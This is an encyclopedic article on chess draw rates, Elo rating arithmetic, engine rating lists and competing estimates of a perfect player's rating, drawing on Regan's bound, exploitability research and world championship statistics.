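# Draw rates and the rating of perfect play in elite human and engine chess

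## Chess ratings, draws and perfect play

The draw rate in chess, the share of games that end in a draw, rises with playing strength. Draws are rare among weak players, become common at master level, and make up most games among the strongest players, human or machine. Some people infer that the best players are already close to perfect play. Others think much stronger play is possible, and estimates of a perfect player's rating run from about 3200 to above 5000. The disagreement has spread beyond chess because some writers take the game as evidence that greater intelligence soon stops bringing further benefits.

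### Elo ratings

The standard measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It is a number computed from a player's results against other rated players. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero, so a player's expected score in a game is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the Elo formula for the expected score is

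E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a player with a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it gives the same figure for a player rated 2400 against one rated 2200 as for 1800 against 1600 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026).

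The formula gives a total score but not the split between wins, draws and losses. Seventy-six points from 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Two players rated 200 points apart could therefore draw none of their games or almost half of them.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the predicted score and K is a constant that scales the change. Suppose K is 10 for both players and the 2400 player draws with the 2200 player. The 2400 player scored 0.5 when the formula predicted 0.76, and so loses 2.6 points, which the 2200 player gains. Once actual scores match predicted ones, ratings stay the same on average.

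This arithmetic does not tie the scale to quality of play. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same. Likewise, if all players in a pool improved equally, their results against one another would not change, and neither would their ratings.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove found something close to this in 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. The draw rate rose from about 24 percent until early 2020 to about 28 percent after the pandemic, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Players rated 2000 in the later period drew about as often as players rated 2144 in the earlier one. The change had little effect on ratings because similar numbers of wins and losses turned into draws, which leaves the expected score almost the same. The two economists point to the much stronger free chess programs that appeared in autumn 2020, which players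 of all levels could use to prepare. They can only infer this cause, because their data contain results but no moves.

A rating has meaning only within a pool of players whose games connect them. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, rates humans on their tournament games against other humans. CCRL, a volunteer group, rates chess programs on games between them under fixed conditions. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition for programs, keeps its own ratings. Hardly any games link FIDE's pool to the other two, and hardware, time limits and opponents differ between CCRL and TCEC, so 2800 on one list is not the same strength as 2800 on another. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019), a blog essay, proposes linking the human and computer scales by weakening some programs to around human level, having them play humans, and then having them play stronger programs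 in steps of 200 points. According to the essay, the two scales may be drifting apart without such a link.

Large rating gaps are hard to measure even within one pool. Solved for the gap D, the formula is D = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)). Nineteen wins and a draw in twenty games give E = 0.975 and a gap of about 636 points. If the draw were a win, E would be 1 and the formula would give no finite number, so the match would show little more than that the gap is large. The scale also has no built-in maximum. A perfect player would have some rating in any given pool, but finding it takes evidence about how that player would score.

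### Perfect play and errors

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end. Therefore, as the mathematician Ernst Zermelo argued in 1913, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A position's game-theoretic value is the result of play from it when neither side makes a mistake.

In principle, one can find the value of any position by working backwards from checkmate, which is a loss for the side that is mated. A position is a win if the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. When repeating this step produces no new wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Chess has roughly 4.8 × 10^44 possible positions, too many for anyone to do this for the whole game. Computers have done it for endings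 with up to seven pieces, including kings, and the resulting databases are called tablebases.

A move can preserve or worsen the game-theoretic value of a player's own position, but it can't improve it. A result-changing error is a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. If the starting position is a draw, every decisive game (one that somebody wins) must contain at least one such error. A drawn game may contain none, or errors on both sides that cancel out.

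The ninth game of the 2026 world championship match seems to have been drawn because errors cancelled out. According to the Lichess report *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), both players ran very short of time and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was on the verge of losing. Then the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, blundered on move 32, and the players agreed to a draw on move 41. If Gukesh's position was lost and the starting position is a draw, the game contained at least two result-changing errors, but the statistics count it like any other draw.

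Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw with perfect play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) calls this "widely hypothesised", and its experiments are consistent with it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, played both sides of thousands of games. White scored 51.8 percent at one second per move and 50.8 percent at one minute per move, and the share of draws rose with the longer thinking time. We would expect this pattern if the advantage of moving first is too small to force a win. However, the results are only weak evidence against a forced win that is far too deep for AlphaZero to find in a minute.

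Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, or even that White can at least draw. The second claim would be easy to prove if players could pass. If White had no winning first move, White could pass, and Black would face the same position with no winning move either. But chess does not allow passing, and in some positions having to move is a disadvantage.

Game theorists distinguish several degrees of "solved", and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) takes its definitions from a 2002 taxonomy. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of its starting position is known, weakly solved when a strategy that achieves this value from the start is also known, and strongly solved when an optimal strategy is known from every legal position. Checkers was weakly solved in 2007 and is a draw with perfect play. Chess is unsolved in all three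 senses. When Elon Musk wrote in September 2026 that chess "will be fully solved one day", Dornbusch (2026) replied in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that Musk was right about how few moves in a position deserve serious thought, but that the problem was the word "solved".

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proved that chess has the same game-theoretic value with or without its repetition rules, which let a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. A player who can force a win without these rules can also force one without ever repeating a position, so if perfect play leads to a draw, the rules are not the reason.

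The proof uses another rule, which ends the game as a draw after a long enough run of quiet moves (moves that neither capture nor advance a pawn). Each winning position has a maximum number of consecutive quiet moves that could already have been played while still leaving time to win. A quiet move makes the run one longer, so the next position in the winning line must have a higher maximum than the last. The line therefore cannot return to an earlier position, because that position's maximum would have to be higher than itself. Seven adds that the theorem does not cover changes to the permitted number of quiet moves, which might alter the value of the game.

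### Engines and their matches

An engine is a chess-playing program that searches through possible continuations and judges the resulting positions. The best known is Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. It judges positions with a neural network that, according to the Stockfish team, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. The search tries moves, replies and replies to the replies, drops lines that look poor, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force.

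AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open project that followed it, work somewhat differently. According to Tomašev and colleagues, AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The probabilities guide a search through many possible continuations, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most often.

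Engines usually measure a side's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +150 means White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. A lead of more than three pawns is normally decisive, so *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), a blog post on measuring the quality of human moves, excludes such positions from its analysis.

A centipawn figure is an estimate on a numerical scale, but a position's game-theoretic value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. A position at +80 may be a win or a draw, so a move that lowers the evaluation to +40 may turn a win into a draw or leave a drawn position drawn. For positions that tablebases don't cover, there is usually no way to be certain which.

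An engine with fixed settings tends to play the same move whenever it meets the same position. Without some source of variation, two engines would keep repeating the same few games. To avoid this in AlphaZero's games against itself, Tomašev and colleagues added some randomness to the first ten moves on each side. Tournament organisers prescribe the opening moves instead. Since the best engines draw most games that start out level, organisers often choose a biased opening, which leaves one side clearly better. They then have the engines play it twice with colours reversed and score the two games together as a game pair, so that neither engine benefits from starting with the better side.

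The final of TCEC's nineteenth season, in 2020, shows why the pairing matters. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 54.5 points to 45.5 over 100 games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 19*, Stockfish won 18 games and lost 9, and Black won none. White won both games in eight of the fifty pairs, so sixteen of the 27 decisive games cancelled out and gave no evidence of which engine was better. Stockfish won ten pairs and Leela one. The 73 percent draw rate depended on the openings the organisers chose as well as on the strength of the engines.

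### The highest current ratings

Magnus Carlsen of Norway led FIDE's list for January 2026 with a rating of about 2840. Carlsen's peak was 2882, in May 2014.

Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processor cores, led CCRL's (2026) blitz (fast-game) list for standard chess on 16 May 2026, with a rating of 3792, plus or minus about ten points. Newer versions are stronger. The Stockfish team reports that version 19, which CCRL began testing on 5 September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 and wins more than three game pairs for each one it loses. Under the Elo formula, a 44-point lead gives an expected score of 56 percent. An engine can win far more pairs than it loses and still finish only modestly ahead on points, because so many pairs are tied.

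Carlsen's and Stockfish's ratings come from separate pools, so the difference of about 950 points is not a reliable prediction of how a match between them would go. By the formula, it would leave Carlsen with less than half a point from 100 games. Engine lists also vary a good deal in the rating they give the same program. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) rates Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The German tester Stefan Pohl puts the same version at 3854, a figure set by convention to anchor the rest of his list. Pohl (2026) cautions in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* that engine ratings are not human Elo ratings. A single post by Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 both 4093 and 3829, on two lists that use different sets of shuffled starting positions.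 Banks advises readers to look at several lists.

An estimate of a perfect player's rating means little without knowing which pool of players it refers to. *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* suggested that perfect play might rate as low as 3600 on the scale used for human players. Stockfish's rating of 3792 on a CCRL list does not refute that estimate, because CCRL rates engines in a separate pool.

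## What a draw rate can prove about the distance to perfect play

When engines draw nearly all their games, a perfect player seems to have few points left to win. The Elo formula can give the rating gap only if we know how often the perfect player would beat the engine. Games between engines do not measure that rate, which also depends on what "perfect" means.

### The rating gap for a given win rate

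Assume that the starting position is a draw. An error-free player, which never makes a result-changing error, then never loses. If it beats an engine in a fraction w of games and draws the rest, its expected score is

E = w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2

and the engine's is (1 − w)/2. The rating gap, 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)), becomes

D = 400 × log10((1 + w)/(1 − w))

| Games the error-free player wins (w) | Its expected score | Rating gap (D) |
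|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 98% | 99% | 798 |

An engine that lost one game in 50 to an error-free player and drew the other 49 would be rated only 7 points below that player. Even an engine that lost half its games and drew the rest would be 191 points below, about the difference between the 2500 required for the grandmaster title and the 2700 of the human elite. The gap becomes very large only when draws almost disappear. Going from one draw in 50 games to one in 500 adds 400 points to it.

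A small w would therefore put the ceiling close to today's engines, at least for this kind of perfect player, but w is hard to find.

### Why engine games do not reveal the win rate

Suppose two equally strong engines draw 98 of every 100 games, so each loses about one game in a hundred. This does not prove that an error-free player would also beat them about once in a hundred games, which would put them three or four rating points below perfect play.

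That conclusion assumes that the engines exploit each other's losing errors. If each engine reached a lost position in half of its games, but its opponent found the win in only one in fifty of those games, each engine would still lose about one game in a hundred, and the draw rate would still be about 98 percent. But an error-free player that reached the same positions as either engine's opponent would win half the games and draw the rest, which corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points.

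Errors are most likely to go unpunished between engines that judge positions similarly. An engine that wrongly evaluates a position as safe may enter it, and an opponent that makes the same mistake will not look for the win. For this reason, Norm Pollock, who writes tools for analysing engine games, recommended in the forum thread *Perfect play* leaving out games between versions or derivatives of one program. Kai Laskos, another contributor, suspected that most engines then rated above 3000 were mildly related and that their draw rates were inflated.

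Results between related engines can also mislead in the other direction. *13 years of computer chess*, a thread about knight handicaps, reports that Komodo, a leading engine of the 2010s, managed only three draws in 404 fast games when it started without a knight against an older version of itself. That result puts a knight's value at well over a thousand rating points, compared with about 700 in earlier tests against unrelated engines.

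*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) provides some direct evidence that strong engines misjudge positions. It compared Leela Chess Zero evaluations that should logically be equal and found clear failures. When two such evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong, so the test needs no stronger player as a judge. However, Leela searched only 400 nodes (positions in its search tree) per evaluation, far fewer than in a tournament game, and a wrong evaluation does not always lead to a losing move.

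The win rate also depends on which positions the opponent aims for. Ordinary engines head for positions they consider good, so two of them may never reach the positions they play worst. A cleverer opponent could seek those positions out. The best examples come from Go. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), a program learned to beat an AlphaZero-style player by not passing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ended the game, and the AlphaZero-style player lost after predicting a certain win. Its network had given passing such a low probability that its search barely examined the move until the end. The paper tentatively suggests that the network had seen such boards only early in its training and had since forgotten that they were losing positions.

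Even a very strong program can have that weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, a Go program running at superhuman strength. By the Elo formula, a 97 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. The opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, though they were not good at Go in general.

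### Regan's bound

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, has proposed a way to put an upper limit on the rating of a perfect player without knowing how it would play. If an engine scores at least a fraction s against every possible opponent, no opponent can score more than 1 − s against it. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than 400 × log10((1 − s)/s) points above the engine.

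In the blog post *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), Regan argues that if a player rated 2800 can draw just one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating cannot exceed 3600. To reach 4000 against humans, an engine would have to concede only one draw in 500 games. Regan then applies the argument to engines, suggesting that Komodo and Stockfish could perhaps already draw one game in five against any player, which is a score of 10 percent. With Komodo rated about 3300, that would put the rating of perfect play under 3700. *Thanks for Additivity* (2015) makes the same assumption but starts from 3250 and arrives at about 3600.

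In the 2016 forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan stated the premise as a score of at least 10 percent and gave the resulting limit as 366 points above the engine. The formula gives 382. The lower figure comes from FIDE's official conversion table (2023), which follows the normal distribution, as *Performance rating (chess)* explains. The choice of curve matters more for lopsided scores. For 99 percent, the table gives 677 points and the formula 798, so by the table, the human who draws one game in 50 would limit the engine's rating to about 3480.

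*Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts the engine's guaranteed score against any opponent at 10 to 15 percent. Regan applied this to Stockfish's rating of 3226 on TCEC's list, which he considered closer to the human scale than CCRL's, and got a ceiling between 3500 and 3600. He made a much stronger assumption in his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), which call a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25 percent against every opponent, for example by drawing half its games. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines meet this standard on ordinary hardware, with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3800s.

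The ceiling thus rose by more than 200 points in ten years because the engine's own rating went up, even though Regan's assumption about the engine became more favourable. If the 2015 and 2025 ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish 17 would already be at or above the ceiling that Regan derived from Komodo. They may well not be on the same scale, since both the lists and the engines on them have changed. A match would be a better test. If Stockfish 17 scored more than 90 percent against a slightly randomised version of the 2015 Komodo, Regan's earlier assumption would be false.

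The randomising is essential because an engine that always played the same move in the same position would be vulnerable to an opponent who knew its moves in advance and had prepared a win against them. Regan would have the engine choose at random between moves it evaluates as equal, but always play the best move if it was ahead by, say, a fifth of a pawn. This should weaken the engine only slightly and make any single prepared line unreliable.

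The premise is still a conjecture, and Regan presents it as one. It covers every possible strategy, including ones nobody has written, so no number of matches against existing engines can prove it, but a single opponent could refute it. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan gave the example of an "AlphaZero+" that scored over 90 percent. A score above 75 percent would refute the 2025 version.

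Regan's main evidence is that the strongest available opponents have come nowhere near such scores. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 games and drew 72, so Stockfish still took 36 percent of the points. But AlphaZero was trained against itself, not specifically to exploit Stockfish. Matches among ordinary Go programs would have suggested that KataGo, too, could count on a fair share of points against anyone, yet it scored less than 3 percent against the opponents trained by Wang and colleagues. Choosing randomly between near-equal moves might not have prevented those losses, because KataGo's weakness extended to a whole class of positions, humans could learn to exploit it without a computer's help, and it survived further training designed to remove it.

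Chess engines are less exposed to this kind of attack than Go programs. Regan calls chess a "draw attractor" because so many positions are draws that an engine can often make several inferior moves and still not lose. An attacker would have to force the engine into a lost position in most games. That makes a 25 percent guarantee more believable for Stockfish than for a Go program, but testing it would still require trying to build such an attacker.

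The argument also weakens if chess is a forced win for White, a possibility Peter Gerdes raised in the comments on *Truth From Zero?*. If only one move in each position preserved the win, Stockfish would have to find every one of them to beat a perfect opponent. Gerdes thought it very unlikely that Stockfish would, since engines still disagree about the best move in many positions. The objection applies only if winning moves are that rare, and most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw.

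Regan offered a second reason for a nearby ceiling, based on how engines improve. Mark Lefler, one of Komodo's developers, had listed several possible improvements worth 10 to 20 points each. If the best is worth 20 points and each later one is worth 95 percent as much as the one before, all future improvements together add 20/0.05 = 400 points. The total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the nth improvement were instead worth 20/n points (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), the sum would grow without limit. Regan expects the faster decline in chess because most improvements are too small to change a draw into a win by themselves.

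### Error-free and best-exploiting players

Regan's bound applies to every opponent, so it does not need a definition of perfect play, but a rating for "the perfect player" does. The programmer cosmobobak, whose engine ranked about twelfth in the world, distinguishes two players that people tend to confuse. The error-free player never worsens the game-theoretic value of its position and picks arbitrarily among the moves that preserve it. The best-exploiting player chooses the move with the best expected score against its particular opponent.

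The error-free player might look unimpressive. If chess is a draw, almost every first move probably keeps the draw, so this player is as likely to push a rook's pawn one square as to advance in the centre. It could keep giving up small advantages until only one move kept the draw, and then find that move every time. Uri Blass, an engine tester, similarly argued in *Perfect play* that such a player would usually draw with Stockfish because it would not set Stockfish any problems.

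The perfect player's rating would then depend mostly on its opponents. If it won two games in a hundred and drew the rest against engines averaging 3600, its rating would be about 3607. With the same results against grandmasters averaging 2700, its rating would be 2707. Stockfish would achieve a far higher rating against those grandmasters, so it could finish ahead of the perfect player in a tournament even though nobody could beat the perfect player.

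Laskos disagreed with Blass and expected even a player that simply followed a complete tablebase to reach about the level that extrapolations from draw rates suggest, around 4400. They differ over how often Stockfish would make mistakes against an opponent that doesn't try to provoke them. There are also many possible error-free players. One could use the tablebase to rule out every move that would worsen the result, then let Stockfish choose among the rest. This player would be as free of errors as one that picks at random, but probably much harder for another engine to draw against.

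The best-exploiting player, by contrast, might play a move that loses against correct play if it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation and go wrong later. It would also aim for long, complicated positions in which Stockfish had the most chances to err. cosmobobak expects this player to beat Stockfish from the normal starting position, and guesses that the two kinds of player are thousands of rating points apart when measured against Stockfish. Whatever the size of the gap, the best-exploiting player never does worse than an error-free player, because it can copy one whenever that would score best.

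### Why one number may not be enough

Under the Elo model, rating leads add up, so if A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A is 400 above C. This can fail when a player exploits a particular opponent's weaknesses.

Consider a specialist that always plays the moves the best-exploiting player would choose against Stockfish, whoever its opponent actually is. Suppose it scores 90 percent against Stockfish. An error-free player punishes a few of its risky moves and scores 51 percent against it, and also scores 51 percent against Stockfish. If the three play equal numbers of games against one another, the Elo ratings that best fit the results put the specialist 93 points above the error-free player and Stockfish 108 points below the error-free player. None of the three predictions is right:

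| Pairing | Actual score of the player named first | Score predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free player against specialist | 51% | 37% |
| Error-free player against Stockfish | 51% | 65% |
| Specialist against Stockfish | 90% | 76% |

The error-free player beats both of the others on balance but does not have the highest rating. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) analyses a three-player game with this structure. It shows that Elo ranks the top two players in the wrong order over a considerable range of scores, when the best player wins narrowly and the second-best beats the third by a wide margin.

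True cycles are worse. Suppose each of three engines has a weakness that another exploits, so that A scores 75 percent against B, B scores 75 percent against C, and C scores 75 percent against A. Their total scores are equal, so their ratings are equal, and Elo predicts a score of 50 percent in every game. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the system still balances at exactly one set of ratings, so a stable rating doesn't prove that a single number describes the player well.

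Cycles do occur in human chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used data from more than a billion online games to count cycles at different rating levels. Cycles were most common at middling ratings, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. This gives some support to rating elite players with one number. But the data come from humans who were trying to play well in general, so they are weak evidence about a player designed to exploit one particular engine.

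Regan's bound has the same problem. It limits what any player can score in a match against one engine, whereas a rating on a list also reflects games against other opponents. A player that scored 75 percent against Stockfish might score much better against weaker engines than Stockfish does, and so be rated more than 200 points above it. Regan allows for this in the 2014 post by adding that the limit holds at least in matches against that engine.

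### An upper bound from random moves

Another way to put an upper limit on the rating of a perfect player is to compare that player with one that picks legal moves at random. Very rarely, the random player will pick good moves throughout a game and draw. The probability of such a draw limits how large the rating gap between them can be.

Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 35 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves per side. If exactly one of the 35 moves always keeps the draw, a player who moves at random finds all 40 with probability (1/35)^40, or about 1.7 × 10^−62, and its expected score is half of that. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 24,800 points. A random mover received a rating of 477 in one tournament of weak and strong chess algorithms, so the perfect player's rating would be at most about 25,300.

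This limit is far too high to settle any live dispute, and it may not hold. Many positions have several moves that keep the draw, which would lower the figure, but a perfect player could also raise it by prolonging the game to give its opponent more chances to go wrong. The same calculation gives about 40,000 for games of 64 moves per side, a typical length for games between computers. The starting figure of 477 is also doubtful, because many of the algorithms in that tournament were deliberately absurd, and a random mover would probably rate much lower among humans.

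Assuming a stronger opponent gives a lower figure. Suppose a player chooses at random among three sensible moves in each position, one of which always keeps the draw. Over 40 moves, the gap between this player and perfect play is about 7,750 points. If the player is no stronger than Carlsen was at his peak of 2882, the perfect player's rating is at most about 10,600. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that one of the three moves always keeps the draw, which nobody can check for chess as a whole.

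### Draws and the width of the rating scale

Ratings in chess cover a narrower range than they would if draws were rare. Regan uses an artificial game to show how rules can narrow the range. The players first toss a coin. If it lands heads, they play chess as usual, and if it lands tails, a second toss decides the winner. Nobody can expect to score more than 75 percent at this game, so by the rating formula a perfect player would be at most 191 points above a beginner, even though the beginner would be no better at chess.

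Draws also narrow rating gaps, particularly between strong players. The 72 draws in AlphaZero's match against Stockfish limited its lead to about 100 rating points. If the two had replayed each drawn game until one won, AlphaZero would probably have scored far more. A score of 95 percent would have meant a lead of more than 500 points.

*Truth From Zero?* compares engine and human ratings in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5185 in Go, more than 1,500 points above the best humans. In shogi, AlphaZero approached 4500, also more than 1,500 points above the top human, who was at 2703. In chess, it stayed under 3500, less than 700 points above the best humans. Regan attributes the smaller lead in chess to draws. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, draws make up well over half of top-level chess games but under 2 percent of shogi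 games, and Go tournaments use rules that make draws impossible.

The comparison is rough because the three rating scales come from separate pools, and the games may also differ in how much there is to learn. The psychologist László Mérő measured this by counting the steps from a beginner to the human champion, where a player one step higher scores 75 percent against the player below. As Regan recalls the figures, chess had 11 steps, shogi 14 and Go 25. Go's wider range could explain part of the machines' larger lead there. Range explains much less of the larger lead in shogi, where the human range is only about a quarter wider than in chess but the machine's lead was more than twice as large. That fits Regan's explanation, because draws compress the chess scale most at the top, where they are most common.

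## Draws between elite human players

World championship matches give the longest record of games between the best human players, going back to the first official match in 1886. In the eight matches below, the draw rate ranges from 25 to 100 percent. The figures cover only the slow, classical games that make up the main part of a match, not the faster tie-break games.

| Match | Format | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
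|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886, Steinitz–Zukertort | First to 10 wins | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 1927, Alekhine–Capablanca | First to 6 wins | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| 1984–85, Karpov–Kasparov | First to 6 wins (stopped early) | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | Best of 12 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 2021, Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi | Best of 14 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2023, Ding–Nepomniachtchi | Best of 14 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
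| 2024, Gukesh–Ding | Best of 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 2026, Sindarov–Gukesh (to 6 December) | Best of 14 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Sindarov led the 2026 match by two points after ten games, and Gukesh had not won any, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026), so eight of the ten games were draws. The first four games were drawn. In the fifth, Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost rook ending. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls the offer the first major mistake of the match. Sindarov also won the sixth game, in 25 moves with Black, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026).

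### Is the championship draw rate rising?

The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 percent of the games in the 1886 match were decisive, compared with under 25 percent in Carlsen's five championship matches. It attributes the change to skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

The matches in between complicate this explanation. José Raúl Capablanca's two title matches, in 1921 and 1927, produced 35 draws in 48 games (73 percent), and the five matches from 2018 onwards have produced 44 in 61 (72 percent). The championship draw rate is much higher than in 1886, but these matches show no steady rise since the 1920s.

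The match results can't rule out a rise in the draw rate either, because each match has so few games. If every game between two elite players had a 70 percent chance of ending in a draw, a 14-game match would produce between 7 and 13 draws about 96 percent of the time, so draw rates of 50 and 93 percent would both be unremarkable. Even the two pooled figures, 73 and 72 percent, are so uncertain that the true rate could have risen by around 15 points. The twelve straight draws of 2018 are more unusual, since at a 70 percent draw rate they would occur in about one twelve-game match in 70.

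The draw rate also depends on who is playing. In 1910, Emanuel Lasker drew eight of his ten games against Carl Schlechter. Later that year, he drew only three of eleven against Dawid Janowski and won the other eight. Carlsen and Caruana were only three rating points apart when they met in 2018, which made many draws more likely.

The match format can also affect the draw rate. In the 1984 world championship, the title went to the first player to win six games, and draws did not count. Anatoly Karpov led Garry Kasparov by four wins to none after nine games, so Karpov could wait for mistakes, while Kasparov had strong reason to avoid another loss. The next 17 games were draws. FIDE eventually stopped the match and limited the 1985 rematch to 24 games. Sixteen of those were draws, a rate of 67 percent, compared with 83 percent for the whole first match. The new format may have lowered the draw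 rate, although a difference of that size could also be chance.

### Draw rates in larger collections

Tournament records provide better evidence of a long-term rise, in which the draw rate more than doubled before chess computers existed. In 1946, W. F. Streeter examined 5,598 games from 45 international tournaments. Draws made up 14 percent of the games from 1851 to 1878, 32 percent from 1881 to 1914, and 37 percent from 1919 to 1932.

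Estimates of the draw rate for players rated above 2700 range from just under 60 percent to about 75 percent. An analysis commissioned by the grandmaster András Adorján found that, in a 2003 database, similarly rated players at or above 2700 drew 58 percent of their 1,669 games, compared with 32 percent for players below 2100. In 2017 and 2018, the rate for players above 2750 passed 70 percent. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts the usual elite rate at around 65 to 75 percent.

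These figures can't be compared directly, because the samples use different rating limits and a rating of 2700 may not represent the same quality of play in 2003 as in 2018. But all the figures fit the pattern that stronger players draw more often.

Results from fast chess suggest that accuracy is an important reason elite players draw so often. At the 2009 World Blitz Championship, where many of the world's best players had only a few minutes per game, 26 percent of the 462 games ended in draws. Elite players make more mistakes when they have less time, and they draw much less often than in slow games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, estimates that even with ten minutes per player plus two seconds per move, play is about 200 rating points weaker than in classical games.

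### The increase after 2020

Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the draw rate in tournament games rose from about 24 to 28 percent when Stockfish 12 was released in September 2020. It was the first version of Stockfish to evaluate positions with a neural network, and it gained roughly 130 points on engine rating lists. The economists had to establish whether the same kinds of games were ending in draws more often or whether different people were playing after the pandemic.

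Ben-Moshe and Genesove's strictest test uses only pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic, with the same player having White in both periods. The draw rate rose from 29.7 percent in about 87,000 earlier games to 34.4 percent in about 77,000 later ones. After adjusting for changes in the players' ratings, they still found an increase of about four percentage points, almost exactly the same as in the full sample. Changes in who played whom therefore cannot explain most of the rise.

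Before the pandemic, the draw rate at given ratings had been rising by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, so the increase does not look like the continuation of an older trend either. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 onwards, the rate was higher than in any month from the earlier period. It showed no sign of falling by late 2023, which counts against the idea that players were just cautious or out of practice when tournaments resumed.

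This had little visible effect on ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared players' positions in the rankings three years apart, first before the pandemic and then across it. For players who started in the same fifth of the rankings, the typical later position differed by at most 0.2 percentiles between the two comparisons. If only some players had benefited from the new engines, they should have climbed past the others. Ben-Moshe and Genesove conclude that players across the rating range probably benefited, though not necessarily by the same amount.

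The results are less informative about elite players, because the main analysis covers average ratings from 1700 to 2300 and only about 4 percent of the players were rated above 2300. For two equally rated players, the estimated draw rate rose from 27 to 29 percent at 1700, from 30 to 35 percent at 2000 and from 40 to 45 percent at 2300. However, the improvement in playing strength that would account for the extra draws falls from 206 rating points at 1700 to 82 at 2300, and would reach zero at about 2690 if the same linear trend continued. The trend may not continue, but the study gives no reason to assume that elite players improved as much as club players did.

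The study also cannot show why players drew more often, because it has no data on moves, preparation or engine use. They might have defended better, played safe openings suggested by engines, or become more willing to accept draw offers.

When two players' ratings averaged 2000 and differed by 200 points, the favourite's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the weaker player's chance rose by 0.5. If both players had only become more willing to agree to draws, we would expect the weaker player to win less often too. This is weak evidence against that explanation, however, because expected scores barely changed in games between recurring pairs.

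### Agreed draws and incentives

Most draws in chess are by agreement, sometimes long before the position is clearly drawn. At the 1962 Candidates Tournament, which chose the challenger for the world championship, Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve of their games against one another, in an average of 19 moves. There is good evidence that they had arranged this in advance. In 1977, Viktor Korchnoi needed only a draw in the last game of a match against Petrosian to reach the next round of qualifying for the championship, so he offered one even though he had a winning position.

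Similarly, in the last classical game of the 2018 championship, Carlsen offered Caruana a draw on move 31 despite having the better position and more time on the clock. The draw sent the match to a rapid tie-break, in which Carlsen was the favourite, and he won all three games. The twelfth draw therefore reflected Carlsen's assessment of the tie-break as well as the quality of the moves.

Cautious play can raise a player's draw rate without making the player any stronger. Suppose a player can choose between two openings against an equally strong opponent. In the safe one, the player wins 5 percent of the games, loses 5 percent and draws 90 percent. In the sharp one, the player wins 30 percent, loses 30 percent and draws 40 percent. The expected score is 50 percent in both cases, but the draw rate is more than twice as high with the safe opening.

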